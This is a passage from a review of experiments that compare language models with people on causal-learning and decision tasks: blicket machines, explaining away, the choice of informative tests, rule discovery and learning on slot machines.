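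Kosoy, Chan and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Understanding How Machines Can Learn Causal Overhypotheses*, described the demonstrations in words for GPT-3 and for PaLM, a Google model. The prompts reported these events:

| | Striped machine | Dotted machine |
|---|---|---|
| Hypotheses given | pyramid: off; sphere: off; pyramid and sphere: on | cone: on; cylinder: off; cone and cylinder: on |
| Hypotheses not given | pyramid: off; cube: off; pyramid and sphere: on | cone: off; cylinder: off; cone and dome: on |

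The bottom row repeats the pattern of D, E and F, so either machine could be following either rule.

The next machine had a checkerboard pattern and came with three new objects: a prism, a frustum (a cone without its tip) and a torus (a ring). The torus activated the machine by itself in the disjunctive version, but only together with the prism in the conjunctive version. The children had to run their own tests, while the models' prompt listed the results for nearly every combination. The models then had to say which objects were blickets and whether the new machine behaved like the striped one or the dotted one. When the demonstrations were ambiguous, the right answer about the machine was that it was impossible to tell.

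Both models received this "freeform" prompt, which is close to the children's script. PaLM also received a version with two worked examples, each with a sample answer. The table shows how many of the true blickets each model named, how many other objects it wrongly included, and whether it matched the new machine to the right one.

| Condition | GPT-3, freeform | PaLM, freeform | PaLM, worked examples |
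|---|---|---|---|
| Given, disjunctive | 1 of 1, 6 wrong; right match | 1 of 1, 1 wrong; wrong match | 1 of 1; right match |
| Given, conjunctive | 2 of 2, 1 wrong; right match | 2 of 2; right match | 2 of 2; right match |
| Not given, disjunctive | 1 of 1, 7 wrong | 0 of 1 | 1 of 1, 1 wrong |
| Not given, conjunctive | 2 of 2, 7 wrong | 2 of 2 | 1 of 2, 1 wrong |

Kosoy and colleagues conclude that the models can't express uncertainty about the rule and struggle when they aren't given the hypotheses. This is a lot to conclude from twelve responses, one for each cell of the table. GPT-3 ran at a temperature of 0.7, so another run could have given different answers.

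The full published prompts and responses give more reasons for caution. The question about the striped and dotted machines offered no way to answer "I can't tell", and GPT-3 chose one of the two machines every time. PaLM did once express uncertainty, writing that it was impossible to work out how the checkerboard machine worked, but this was a mistake because the evidence about that machine was sufficient.

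GPT-3's long lists of blickets were less wrong than they look in the table. The question in the prompt, "which objects are blickets", did not specify a machine. In the first condition, GPT-3 named seven objects, four of which were blickets on one of the three machines, but the scoring counted only the torus as correct.

One of PaLM's worked examples in the "not given" conditions had a wrong answer. The purple cone turned the machine on by itself, but in the sample answer the cone was "maybe" a blicket and the red dome, which nobody had tried alone, definitely was one. PaLM then answered both test questions in the same form, with one definite blicket and one "maybe", so it may have copied the example. The freeform prompt also began with the statement that the machine turns on if a blicket is on it, which is false for a conjunctive machine.

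Even without these faults, the task would be a weak test of over-hypotheses. The evidence about the checkerboard machine was enough to identify its blickets, so a model could ignore the first two machines and still answer correctly. In the experiments with D, E and F, however, the answer depends on what the learner inferred from earlier objects.

### Transmission or discovery

In *Transmission versus Truth, Imitation versus Innovation* (2023), Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik used results like these to argue more broadly that language models imitate, meaning that they pass on what people already know. They compare the models to writing, print and libraries, which also transmit knowledge and have changed human life by doing so. Innovation, in their terms, requires trying to find out the truth about the world, as children do when they play with a blicket machine and change their minds when they are surprised.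 In the Association for Psychological Science's *Artificial Intelligence Systems Excel at Imitation, but Not Innovation*, Yiu says that the models can summarise conventional wisdom but "cannot expand, create, change, abandon, evaluate, and improve on" it as a young human can.

The best reply comes from the blicket task itself. A model can't have read whether the brown torus is a blicket on a machine that a researcher has just invented, so if it works this out from the evidence, it has discovered a fact, even if a trivial one. GPT-3 and PaLM did this unreliably, but some later models are much better. In the study by Samiei and colleagues, where models ran their own tests, GPT-5 identified both the rule and the exact set of blickets for 22 of 24 conjunctive machines and all 24 disjunctive ones. Of the people who did the same task, 34 of 51 succeeded with a conjunctive machine and 48 of 51 with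 a disjunctive one. Other models did far worse than GPT-5, and DeepSeek's chat model solved only one of 24 conjunctive machines. But GPT-5's success is enough to refute the claim that language models as a class can't make such discoveries.

All six models did better on disjunctive machines. *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning* (2026) describes earlier findings of this kind as a disjunctive bias like that of human adults. But the scores alone can't establish a bias, because a conjunctive rule takes more tests to identify and would be harder even for a learner with no preference for either rule.

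One of the answers Yiu's side has to GPT-5's success is that the models may have practised on similar problems. *REASONING GYM* (2025), a collection of automatically generated puzzles for training reasoning models, includes blicket problems in which the model must answer "on", "off" or "undetermined". It isn't known whether GPT-5 trained on anything similar. If it did, it may have applied a well-learned procedure to the task. But practice on many machines is also how a learner acquires an over-hypothesis, and the adults had decades of experience with appliances. Practice would explain where GPT-5's expectations came from, but it wouldn't make its answers about a new machine any less correct.

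A more serious objection is that people supplied the possible rules. The final question in Samiei's experiment described a conjunctive and a disjunctive rule and asked which one applied. Thinking of a kind of rule that nobody has mentioned is much harder than choosing between two given rules, and is closer to what Yiu means by innovation.

Recent evidence also suggests that models can produce a desired effect without understanding its cause. *Treating the Symptom, Missing the Cause* (2026) tested AI agents on simulated biological networks with a hidden fault. The agents could run experiments, and they sometimes restored the network to health while explaining the fault incorrectly. Some had collected the evidence they needed but failed to draw the right conclusion. A player can take the same shortcut with a blicket machine, because putting every object on it at once turns it on under either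 rule. Researchers therefore have to ask the player which objects are blickets and how the machine works, as Samiei's group did, instead of testing whether the player can turn it on.

### When the prompt states the causes

In other experiments, researchers tell the model what causes what and ask it to draw conclusions. These experiments can show whether models share the biases people have when reasoning about a known causal structure.

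When your burglar alarm goes off, you might suspect an intruder. If you then learn that a gale is blowing and that strong wind also sets off the alarm, an intruder seems less likely, even though the wind has no effect on burglars. Psychologists call this explaining away, because one cause accounts for the effect and leaves less reason to believe in the other.

For a numerical case, suppose that each of two causes is present half the time, that either one always produces the effect, and that nothing else does. Once we know that the effect occurred, the probability of the first cause is 2/3. If we then learn that the second cause is absent, it rises to 1, because something must have produced the effect. If we learn that the second cause is present, it falls back to 1/2. The difference between these last two values measures explaining away:

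explaining away = P(cause 1 | effect, no cause 2) − P(cause 1 | effect, cause 2)

Here it is 0.5. This depends on the causes acting disjunctively, meaning that either one alone can produce the effect. If the effect needed both, observing it would prove that both were present, and learning that one was present would add no information.

*Do Large Language Models Reason Causally Like Us?* (Dettki, Lake and colleagues, 2025) compared four models with 48 university students whose answers Bob Rehder and Michael Waldmann had collected for a 2017 paper. In one cover story, high urbanisation and low interest in religion each cause high socio-economic mobility. In one of the 11 questions, participants learn that a society has low mobility and low urbanisation, then rate from 0 to 100 how likely it is to have low interest in religion. The story gives no base rates, so no single number is correct, but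 some patterns of answers make more sense than others.

People show two well-known biases in this task. They explain away too little, and they treat the two causes as related. For example, when told only that a society is highly urbanised, they think low interest in religion is more likely, although the task presents these causes as independent. GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro showed this second bias more strongly than people did. They also did the opposite of explaining away, becoming more confident of one cause after learning that the other was present. GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus explained away more than people did, and Claude came closest to treating the causes as independent.

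One explanation for the human bias is that people imagine a few possible situations instead of calculating. They start with a typical one, in which the causes and the effect are all present or all absent, and change one thing at a time. If they stop early, most of the situations they considered still have both causes or neither, so the causes seem to go together. A model built on this idea fitted people's answers better than a standard causal model, and it improved the fit for every language model except GPT-4o. Other processes could lead to similar associations, so the better fit doesn't mean that the language models imagine situations in this way.

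*Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?* (Dettki, Wu and Rehder, 2026) extended the comparison to more than 20 models. Most showed neither human bias. They explained away much more than people, who averaged about 0.1 on the measure above, and they mostly treated the causes as independent. A minority linked the causes as people do. It seems that training on human writing doesn't necessarily give a model human biases about causes.

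To describe the difference more precisely, the researchers fitted this formula to each participant group and model:

P(effect) = 1 − (1 − b)(1 − m₁)^C₁ (1 − m₂)^C₂

C₁ and C₂ are 1 if a cause is present and 0 if it is absent. m₁ and m₂ are the strengths of the two causes, and b is the probability that the effect occurs without either. The average of m₁ and m₂, minus b, measures how closely a person or model sticks to the stated causes. It is 1 if they treat those causes as completely reliable and as the only ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to 1, and most models scored higher than people, who allowed more for causes that the story didn't mention.

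This could explain much of the human "failure" to explain away. Suppose each cause is present half the time, as before, but has a strength of only 0.5, and the effect occurs 30% of the time without either cause. Explaining away should then be about 0.12, close to what people showed. If the society could have become mobile for many other reasons, finding one of the stated causes makes the other only slightly less likely. Dettki and colleagues acknowledge that their prompts never said whether to consider unmentioned causes, and that people and models may have interpreted this differently. Under the formula, however, weak causes and background causes can't explain people's belief that the two causes tend to occur together.

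The human answers may also understate explaining away, because people in the 2017 study answered by moving a slider that started at 50, while the models typed a number. Dettki and colleagues noted in 2025 that the slider could have kept people's answers near the middle, which would shrink every difference between those answers.

In the 2026 study, the researchers also tested whether the models' answers depended on familiar topics or on prompts free of irrelevant text. They replaced words like "urbanisation" with random strings of letters and digits in some versions and inserted irrelevant sentences in others. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered in much the same way throughout, so it can't have been relying only on what it knew about cities and religion. The smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite was less consistent, but improved considerably when asked to reason step by step before answering. Irrelevant text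 reduced explaining away in many models, and step-by-step reasoning largely restored it. The researchers didn't give people the altered versions, so we don't know whether the irrelevant text would have distracted them too.

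## Choosing experiments: active exploration and rule discovery

In most of the experiments so far, the experimenter chose what evidence the learner saw. Learners who collect their own evidence must also choose tests that distinguish between their hypotheses, and they can be good at choosing tests but bad at interpreting the results, or the reverse. In the four-button game, people lost little through their choice of buttons and more through the conclusions they drew, while the opposite was true of GPT-5 mini. Blicket machines are useful for studying how learners choose tests because we can calculate exactly how informative each test is.

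### What a test is worth

Suppose there are four objects and the machine follows either a disjunctive rule (any blicket turns it on) or a conjunctive rule (all the blickets must be on it together). Each object is either a blicket or not, which gives 2⁴ = 16 possible sets of blickets. With two rule types, there are 32 hypotheses. (This includes the odd case of no blickets, where the machine is always on or always off.) If the hypotheses are equally likely, the information a test provides, in bits, is:

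information gain = log₂(hypotheses before ÷ hypotheses after)

A test that left 8 of the 32 hypotheses possible would provide log₂(32 ÷ 8) = 2 bits of information. Narrowing 32 hypotheses to one takes 5 bits.

Now suppose that A and B are the blickets and the rule is conjunctive. One player tries each object alone, and another leaves out one object at a time:

| Test | One object alone | Hypotheses left | All but one object | Hypotheses left |
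|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A: off | 22 | B, C, D: off | 10 |
| 2 | B: off | 17 | A, C, D: off | 5 |
| 3 | C: off | 14 | A, B, D: on | 2 |
| 4 | D: off | 12 | A, B, C: on | 1 |

After four tests, the first player has gained only 1.4 bits of information and the second has gained all 5. Any conjunctive machine with at least two blickets would produce the first player's results, so they reveal very little about which objects are blickets. The second player learns about a specific object each time, because the machine stays off only if the missing object is needed.

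If the rule were disjunctive, the first player would identify both blickets in four tests, and the second would still have 12 hypotheses left. The two rules are symmetric, so neither is harder to discover if the player can test any combination of objects. A player who starts with single objects is in effect assuming that the rule is disjunctive.

Players don't know a test's result in advance, so they should choose the test with the highest expected information gain, which is the average gain over its possible results. A test whose result is either on or off has an expected gain of at most 1 bit, which it reaches when the two results are equally likely. Testing any two objects first provides this full bit, since 16 hypotheses predict "on" and 16 predict "off". Starting with one object or three provides about 0.9 bits on average, and starting with all four provides only 0.2.

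### Models that explore blicket machines

*Language Agents Mirror Human Causal Reasoning Biases* (GX-Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) turned the blicket task into a text game. Each game had four or eight objects, two of which were blickets. At each step, a model could put one object on the machine or take one off, and after at most 32 steps it had to identify the blickets. The models, which included GPT-4o and DeepSeek's reasoning model, usually found the blickets on disjunctive machines but did much worse on conjunctive ones, especially with eight objects.

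The researchers also wrote a program that always made the move with the highest expected information gain. It found the right answer every time under both rules. With eight objects, it took fewer steps on average for conjunctive machines (12.7) than for disjunctive ones (14.6). But conjunctive machines were harder for a program that moved objects at random, probably because most objects started off the machine.

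These figures, converted from the published averages, show how many of the 512 hypotheses remained at the end of the eight-object games:

| Player | Disjunctive machine | Conjunctive machine |
|---|---|---|
| Best-move program | 1 | 1 |
| GPT-4o | 1 or 2 | 40 |
| DeepSeek reasoning model | 23 | 65 |
| Random moves | 30 | 64 |

The results varied a lot from game to game, but on conjunctive machines DeepSeek's model was on average no better than random moves.

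GX-Chen and colleagues tested interpretation separately by giving all the models the same records of tests. On conjunctive machines, every model did better with the best-move program's record than with GPT-4o's, so badly chosen tests were part of the problem. But only DeepSeek's reasoning model got nearly everything right with the program's record. It therefore interpreted evidence well despite choosing tests badly, while GPT-4o had trouble with both.

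In one game, the light came on when object 7 was added to several others and went off when it was taken away. DeepSeek's model concluded that object 7 was the only blicket, but the machine needed objects 5 and 7 together. The tests the model described fitted both explanations, and it chose the disjunctive one.

Most models also resembled adults in the ambiguous test with objects D, E and F, where they rarely called D a blicket even after seeing a conjunctive machine. GX-Chen and colleagues suspect that models pick up this bias from human writing, but didn't test this. More reasoning didn't remove the bias, and on conjunctive machines o3-mini and o4-mini explored less efficiently at higher reasoning settings.

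### Listing hypotheses and eliminating them

The researchers reduced the bias without further training. They had the model write several hypotheses as short Python functions, each predicting whether the machine would be on for a given set of objects. A program checked these functions against all the results so far and removed any that made a wrong prediction. The model then saw the remaining hypotheses and chose a test to disprove some of them. This cycle repeated, with the model writing new hypotheses if none survived.

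Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model gives two disjunctive hypotheses probabilities of 80% and 15%, and a conjunctive one 5%. If it acts on the most probable hypothesis, it will almost never consider the conjunctive one. The method assigns equal probability to every hypothesis on the list, so once all three are listed, the conjunctive one rises from 5% to 33%. The uncertainty rises from 0.9 to 1.6 bits, which gives the model more reason to look for a test that distinguishes the hypotheses. If the next test eliminates one of the disjunctive hypotheses, the conjunctive one rises to 50%.

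With eight objects, the models explored better and gave more correct answers when they started with more hypotheses. With enough hypotheses, they did as well on conjunctive machines as on disjunctive ones.

Something other than the equal weighting may have caused the improvement. The prompt told the model to consider only rules that required one blicket or all of them, which made the conjunctive rule hard to overlook. GPT-4o similarly improved in the number game when the prompt listed the relevant properties. The program also took over checking hypotheses against past results, which GPT-4o sometimes got wrong. In one answer, GPT-4o wrote that an object had turned the machine on by itself when it hadn't.

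### People who choose their own tests

Adults did poorly with conjunctive rules in the earlier experiments, but they could not choose the evidence they saw. Samiei and colleagues divided 306 adults into three groups of 102. Half of each group had a conjunctive machine and half had a disjunctive one. Explorers could test any combination of four objects and stop when they liked. Each observer watched all the tests and results of one explorer. Proposers suggested tests of their own but saw the results of an explorer's tests instead.

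Six models also played as explorers. The table shows how often each group identified both the rule and the exact set of blickets:

| Player | Conjunctive machine | Disjunctive machine |
|---|---|---|
| Adult explorers | 34 of 51 | 48 of 51 |
| GPT-5 | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| GPT-5 mini | 15 of 24 | 23 of 24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10 of 24 | 19 of 24 |
| deepseek-reasoner | 8 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| o4-mini | 6 of 24 | 18 of 24 |
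| deepseek-chat | 1 of 24 | 11 of 24 |

GPT-5 did better than the average adult on both machines. Samiei and colleagues say that even strong models generally remained below the "top human" explorers on conjunctive machines, but the researchers had selected those people for their perfect scores. The model results are also less precise than they look, because the 24 games were six arrangements played four times each at a temperature of zero.

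Adults made 9.6 tests on average with a conjunctive machine and 6.4 with a disjunctive one. The researchers attribute this difference to a conjunctive rule requiring more evidence. But adults tended to start with single objects and move only gradually to pairs, which is efficient for exploring a disjunctive machine but slow for a conjunctive one. Some of the extra tests may therefore reflect what the adults expected rather than the difficulty of the rule.

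Comparing explorers with observers shows whether explorers do well only because they collect good evidence. In this design, called a yoked control, each observer sees the same evidence as one explorer. On conjunctive machines, 69% of explorers and 45% of observers identified the right set of blickets, while 82% of explorers and 69% of observers identified the rule. Choosing the tests therefore helped people in some way beyond the information the tests provided. An explorer usually has a hypothesis in mind when making a test, while an observer has to work out what the test was for. Explorers could also keep testing until they felt sure.

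Only 12% of proposers found the right blickets. Random guessing would succeed about 6% of the time, so the proposers had hardly learned anything. Samiei and colleagues conclude that planning tests is of little use unless you see the results. That is reasonable, but seeing results that didn't belong to their own tests may simply have confused the proposers.

The study had no yoked models, so it can't show whether models gain anything from choosing their own tests. The closest evidence is GX-Chen's experiment with shared records, where models learned more from the best-move program's tests than from GPT-4o's.

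### Testing a guess by trying to break it

In 1960, Peter Wason told 29 people that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a hidden rule and asked them to find the rule by proposing other triples. The rule was any three numbers in increasing order. People tended to guess something narrower, such as even numbers going up by two, and then propose triples like 8, 10, 12. Such triples fit both rules, so they can't show that the guess is too narrow. Only six people got the rule right the first time they announced it, although 21 eventually found it. Before that first announcement, the six had tried on average 1.79 triples that contradicted their current guess for each one that fitted it, compared with 0.24 for those who got it wrong.

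*Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026) adapted this task for eleven models, counting three Qwen3 models twice, once with reasoning on and once with it off. Each model played 80 games with rules such as "all odd" and "contains a prime". In each of 45 rounds, it gave its current guess, proposed a triple and was told whether the triple fitted the rule. A test was compatible if the triple fitted the model's own guess, and incompatible otherwise.

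In one example, the starting triple is 12, −36, −36 and the hidden rule is that all the numbers are even. A model guesses that the last two numbers must be equal, and tries 2, 4, 4 and then 4, 6, 6. Both fit the hidden rule, so it keeps its guess. Trying 2, 4, 6 would have shown that the guess was wrong.

With the basic instructions, the models made between 0.14 and 0.72 incompatible tests for every compatible one, so they all favoured tests that fitted their guesses. They found the rule in 6% to 73% of games, and models with a higher proportion of incompatible tests tended to find it more often. But finding the rule doesn't always mean that a model learned from its tests. GPT-4o found it in nine of the 80 games, each time with its opening guess, before it had tested anything.

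The researchers then tried two instructions that psychologists had developed for people. Under the first, the model had to find two rules, one for triples called DAX and one for all the others, called MED. Under the second, it had to pick a feature of the previous triple and try the opposite. The average success rate for models with reasoning rose from 42% to 56%. For models without reasoning, the rate was about 19% at the start, 25% with the "opposites" instruction and 13% with the two-rule version.

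Turning on reasoning also raised success rates, though the models ran a smaller share of tests that could contradict their current guess. Qwen3-32B's success rate rose from 33% to 41%, while its ratio of incompatible to compatible tests fell from 0.50 to 0.14. The two smaller Qwen3 models showed the same pattern. Reasoning may have helped the models think of better rules or learn more from each result.

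Jhaveri and colleagues also trained models to test their guesses without the special instruction. They recorded the tests that Qwen3-32B proposed when told to think in opposites, then fine-tuned the same model to produce them in response to the basic prompt. With this in-weights learning, the model's success rate rose from 41% to 64% in the number task and from 57% to 77% in a blicket task that it hadn't trained on. The untrained model did even better on the blicket task, at 86%, when it received the instruction directly. The improvement doesn't always transfer to a new task, since the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 only went from 32% to 34% on blickets.

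### When a positive test is the right one

In 1987, Joshua Klayman and Young-Won Ha argued that testing examples that fit your guess isn't necessarily a bias. A positive test uses an example that fits the guess, and a negative test uses one that doesn't. Which of them can prove the guess wrong depends on how it relates to the true rule:

| Relation of the guess to the rule | Tests that can refute the guess |
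|---|---|
| Guess is too narrow | Negative only |
| Guess is too broad | Positive only |
| Guess and rule partly overlap | Both |
| Guess and rule have nothing in common | Both |

Suppose the rule is "all prime numbers" and a player guesses "contains a prime". The triple 7, 4, 4 fits the guess but not the rule, so this positive test refutes the guess. Any triple that doesn't fit the guess contains no primes and can't fit the rule either, so a negative test would get the answer "no", as the player expected.

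Jhaveri and colleagues acknowledge this objection but say that their rules are generally broad. However, they included some narrow rules, such as "all prime numbers" and "all cube numbers", so their ratio counts some useful tests as signs of confirmation bias.

Bertolazzi, Tentori and Bernardi (2026) avoided much of this problem in *FALSIFYBENCH* by using word categories. For example, the rule might be "animals" while the three starting words are all vertebrates, which encourages a guess that is too narrow. They had another model compare each guess with the rule, and for nearly all of the 12 models tested, the guess was too narrow in more than half of the tests. Models that made more negative tests did better, with a rank correlation of 0.78.

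The strongest reasoning models made mostly negative tests here. GPT-5.2 Chat found the rule in 75% of games, and only 27% of its tests were positive. For the models without reasoning, 66% to 82% of tests were positive, and the best of these models found the rule in 41% of games. This seems to conflict with the Qwen3 results, but Jhaveri and colleagues compared the same models with reasoning on and off, while the models here also differed in other ways. Reasoning alone isn't enough to do well, since the smallest reasoning models did worse than all the models without reasoning.

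Negative tests don't help much if the player is considering the wrong kind of rule. In 92% of the games it lost, GPT-5.2 Chat had guessed at least one rule about spelling, such as all the words starting with the same letter. An earlier number benchmark, *WILT* (2024), was hard for similar reasons. The best model solved only 26% of the problems, even with up to 30 tests per rule.

### When the rule is not among the hypotheses

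Calculating information gain assumes that the player's hypotheses include the right one. *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning* tests cases where they don't. The agents all used Claude Sonnet 4.5 and played with five objects. They identified ordinary conjunctive and disjunctive machines every time, but their instructions described both rules. In the harder version, the machine required A and B together until it had turned on three times. The rule then changed without warning, so that only C turned the machine on.

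One agent had only the task description. A second also had a four-stage plan: test single objects, test combinations, evaluate the hypotheses and verify the answer. A third had this plan plus monitors, which were prompts for a smaller Claude model to check whether, for example, a reliable rule had stopped working. If a monitor found strong evidence of this, it added a stage to the plan and prompted the agent to investigate.

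The third agent, which had the whole system, was right in 89% of games, only slightly more than the 87% for the agent without any help. The agent with only the plan was right in 77%. In games where the agents kept testing after the rule had changed, all three were right at least 97% of the time. The agents differed mainly in when they stopped. The agent with only the plan stopped immediately after the third activation in 22% of games, before it could detect that its answer was out of date, while the other two did so in about 10%.

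The plan was more useful when the new rule was harder, requiring three objects together. There, the plan accounted for 94% of the improvement in accuracy among games where the agents had seen evidence of the change. The additions gave no reliable benefit when the order of the objects mattered or when the machine worked only 70% of the time. The researchers had also written the possibility of a rule change into a monitor, so the agent didn't have to think of it on its own.

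Deciding when to stop is difficult in other tasks too. Hugging Face's *Can LLMs Play the Game of Science* found that overconfidence lowered every model's score in a card game about discovering rules.

Children can solve a problem without finding the rule behind it. In *Learning Mental Models From Unreliable Evidence*, Qin, Gao and colleagues (2026) analysed an experiment in which 100 children aged 7 to 10 had five minutes to open five boxes with 13 keys. A teacher in a video had told them to match keys to boxes by colour, which worked only for the red box. The actual rule was to match the number on the key to the number of shapes on the box. Although 66% of the children opened every box, only 15% then applied the rule to new boxes.

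The children often tried the same key again after it failed. Because a correct key sometimes didn't work the first time, repeating a test could provide information. Suppose a child thinks there is a 50% chance that a key is right, and a right key works 70% of the time. After one failure, the chance that it is right falls to 23%, and after a second to 8%. Qin and colleagues could reproduce the children's overall progress only by including both unreliable evidence and the invention of new hypotheses, although allowing for unreliability didn't significantly improve predictions of individual choices.

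The researchers also had GPT-5.2, GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek V3.2 write possible rules as Python functions, and a separate program used these rules to choose which key to try. The models always began with the colour rule, but 21 of the 100 children tried something else first. When the number of shapes was hidden, the GPT models began inspecting the boxes systematically after a few failures. The children varied much more, and 30 of them never inspected a box. DeepSeek V3.2 never found the rule, even when the prompt listed every relevant detail.

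An earlier version of the paper, *Hypothesis Generation and Inductive Inference in Children and Language Models*, says that models "over-observe and over-comply with instructions" compared with children. The revised version still reports these differences but warns against treating the system as a model of how children think. This caution makes sense because a child uses up some of the five minutes by inspecting a box, while a model gives up almost nothing. Children may also explore differently from adults. In *Active inductive inference in children and adults* (2023), 54 children, aged nine on average, ran more elaborate tests than 50 adults and guessed more complex rules.

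### Evidence that agents find but do not use

*Treating the Symptom, Missing the Cause* found a gap similar to the one between opening the boxes and knowing the rule. Agents repaired simulated gene networks more often than they diagnosed the fault. The study tested seven models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.1, but none released since mid-2026. Comparable results for newer models don't seem to exist yet.

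Because the researchers knew how each network worked, they could calculate which tests would distinguish the real fault from another that initially looked the same. Only 24.1% of the agents' tests could distinguish the two, compared with 19.2% of tests chosen at random. The agents ran so many tests that 91% of sessions included at least one that could, but they gave the right diagnosis in only 30% of those sessions.

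To find out why, the researchers gave models a complete record of tests and two possible faults. When the record also stated what each fault predicted for every test, the models chose the right fault in 88% to 100% of cases. When they had to work out the predictions themselves, the rate fell to between 51% and 74%. Choosing a good test also depends on working out predictions, because a player can't tell whether a test will separate two explanations without knowing what each predicts.

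## Learning from rewards and choosing under risk

A badly chosen test on a blicket machine wastes only the player's time. With slot machines, each choice also determines whether the player gets paid, so the player must decide whether to keep using the machine that has paid best so far (exploiting) or try one that might be better (exploring). Gambles involve no learning because the player reads the odds in advance. Psychologists have decades of human data on both tasks, and both are easy to describe in words.

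### From slot machine to prompt

In a gamble prompt, the model might choose between a 70% chance of $100 and a certain $60 by giving the letter of one option. The expected value of an option is its average payoff over many plays. The gamble's expected value is 0.7 × $100 = $70, so a player who cares only about the average will take it. Preferring the $60 isn't necessarily a mistake, since a player may reasonably dislike risk.

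The prompt for a slot-machine game has to grow with each play. In *In-context learning agents are asymmetric belief updaters*, Schubert, Jagadish and colleagues (2024) told Claude v1.3, an early Anthropic model, that it would visit four casinos 24 times each. Each casino had two machines that paid either 50 cents or nothing, with different probabilities. After each visit, a program added a line to the prompt recording the casino, the machine and the payout. The prompt ended with a question about which machine to play next and an unfinished answer that stopped after the word "Machine", so the model only had to supply a letter. The researchers drew the machines' letters at random and shuffled their order.

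### Fitting equations to the choices

A cognitive model is a small set of equations that predicts each choice from what the player has seen. The standard one for slot machines goes back to Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner's 1972 work on conditioning. It keeps a value V for each machine and updates the value of the chosen machine after every play:

V ← V + rate × (reward − V)

The part in brackets is the prediction error, which is positive when the machine pays more than expected. With a learning rate of 0 the player ignores the outcome, and with a rate of 1 only the latest outcome counts. A second equation, called softmax, turns the values into choice probabilities:

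P(machine k) = exp(β × V of k) ÷ (sum of exp(β × V) over all machines)

If β is 0, the player picks at random. The larger β is, the more reliably the player picks the machine with the higher value.

Suppose a casino has machines B and R. Both values start at 0.25, the rate is 0.4 and β is 10. A player who chooses B, B and then R gives this record:

| Visit | V of B | V of R | Choice | Probability of that choice | Reward |
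|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | B | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.35 | 0.25 | B | 0.73 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.21 | 0.25 | R | 0.60 | 0.50 |

The win raises B to 0.25 + 0.4 × (0.50 − 0.25) = 0.35, and the loss lowers it to 0.35 + 0.4 × (0 − 0.35) = 0.21. After the third visit, R is at 0.35, so the player should choose it next with probability 0.80.

To fit the model, a program multiplies the probabilities of all the choices and searches for the rate and β that maximize the product. Here the product is 0.50 × 0.73 × 0.60, or 0.22. A more optimistic learner might have a rate of 0.8 for positive prediction errors and 0.1 for negative ones. B would then rise to 0.45 and fall only to 0.405, so the switch to R would have a probability of 0.18 and the product would be 0.08. The single rate fits these three choices better because the player left B after one loss.

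A model with two learning rates can always fit at least as well as a model with one, so researchers penalise the extra parameter. Under the formula Schubert's group used, the two-rate model counts as the better explanation of 96 choices only if it makes the whole set about ten times (the square root of 96) as probable as the one-rate model does.

The β in these equations is different from a language model's temperature setting. Schubert and colleagues ran Claude at a temperature of zero, where its answers hardly vary, so any randomness in the fitted model mostly reflects influences on the choice that the equations leave out.

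### GPT-3 as a participant

*Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3* (Binz and Schulz, 2022; journal version 2023) set the pattern for much of this work. In one experiment, Binz and Schulz gave GPT-3 more than 13,000 pairs of gambles and measured its regret, the difference in expected value between the best option and the chosen one. Only the largest of the four GPT-3 models did better than chance, and it did somewhat worse than people. It also showed three of six biases that Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky had described in people. Its preferences changed when the same choice was described as a loss instead of a gain, it favoured guaranteed payoffs even when they were worth slightly less on average, and it treated the difference between a 1% and a 2% chance as more important than the difference between a 41% and a 42% chance.

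They used the horizon task to study exploration. The player first sees four payouts from two machines, without choosing between them, and then makes either one choice or six. If one machine has paid out three times and the other once, the player knows less about the second. Trying it is worth more with six choices left, because the player can use what they learn in later choices. Directed exploration means choosing the less familiar machine more often when more choices remain. Random exploration means choosing less predictably, which can also help the player find a better machine.

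GPT-3 beat people on this task, with an average regret of 2.7 points compared with their 3.2. But the number of remaining choices had no significant effect on how often GPT-3 picked the less familiar machine or on how predictable its choices were, whereas it affects both in people. GPT-3 also strongly preferred the machine it had seen more often, even when there was no reason to. Binz and Schulz suspect that this comes partly from next-word prediction, since a phrase that has just appeared in a text is likely to appear again. With six choices, people started worse than GPT-3 but had caught up by the last one, as we would expect if they used some of their early choices to learn about the machines.

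The two-step task tests planning. The player takes a spaceship to planet X or planet Y, and it lands on the chosen planet 70% of the time and on the other one 30% of the time. Aliens there give the player treasure or junk. Suppose the player chooses X, lands on Y by accident and finds treasure. A model-free learner, which repeats whatever was rewarded, will choose X again. A model-based learner, which uses its knowledge of where the spaceships usually land, will choose Y because that is more likely to lead back to the treasure. People do some of each. GPT-3 showed signs of planning, as it became less likely to repeat its first choice after an accidental landing that led to treasure and more likely to repeat it after one that led to junk.

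GPT-3 looked far less deliberate on short word problems. On all three items of the Cognitive Reflection Test, it gave the intuitive but wrong answer that the puzzles are designed to prompt. Binz and Schulz gave it 12 famous problems in total, and it answered six correctly and made the usual human mistake on the other six. This resemblance to human performance is hard to interpret because GPT-3 had probably been trained on many of these problems, and small changes to them led to wrong answers. One problem asks which of four cards, showing A, K, 4 and 7, you must turn over to test whether every card with a vowel has an even number on the back. GPT-3 correctly chose A and 7. When the same cards appeared in the order 4, 7, A, K, it chose A and K.

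*(Ir)rationality and Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models* (Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi, 2024) tested seven later models on 12 classic problems, ten times each. GPT-4 did best, reaching the right answer by sound reasoning in 69% of its responses. Most of each model's wrong answers differed from the mistake people typically make, and the same model often gave different answers to the same problem.

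GPT-3 also failed a test of causal reasoning. The prompt described substances in wine casks, where A causes both B and C. Finding B in a cask makes C more likely, because A is probably there too, but adding B by hand makes no difference to C. In a second version, B causes A, which causes C, so adding B should make C as likely as finding it does. GPT-3 made the same predictions in both versions. It was right about adding B in the first version, but Binz and Schulz conclude that this was probably an accident.

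### Learning more from wins than from losses

Schubert and colleagues fitted the equations to Claude's choices in the four casinos, and two learning rates explained the choices much better than one. The average rate was 0.87 after a better-than-expected outcome and only 0.10 after a worse-than-expected one. People in an earlier experiment showed the same optimism, but less strongly.

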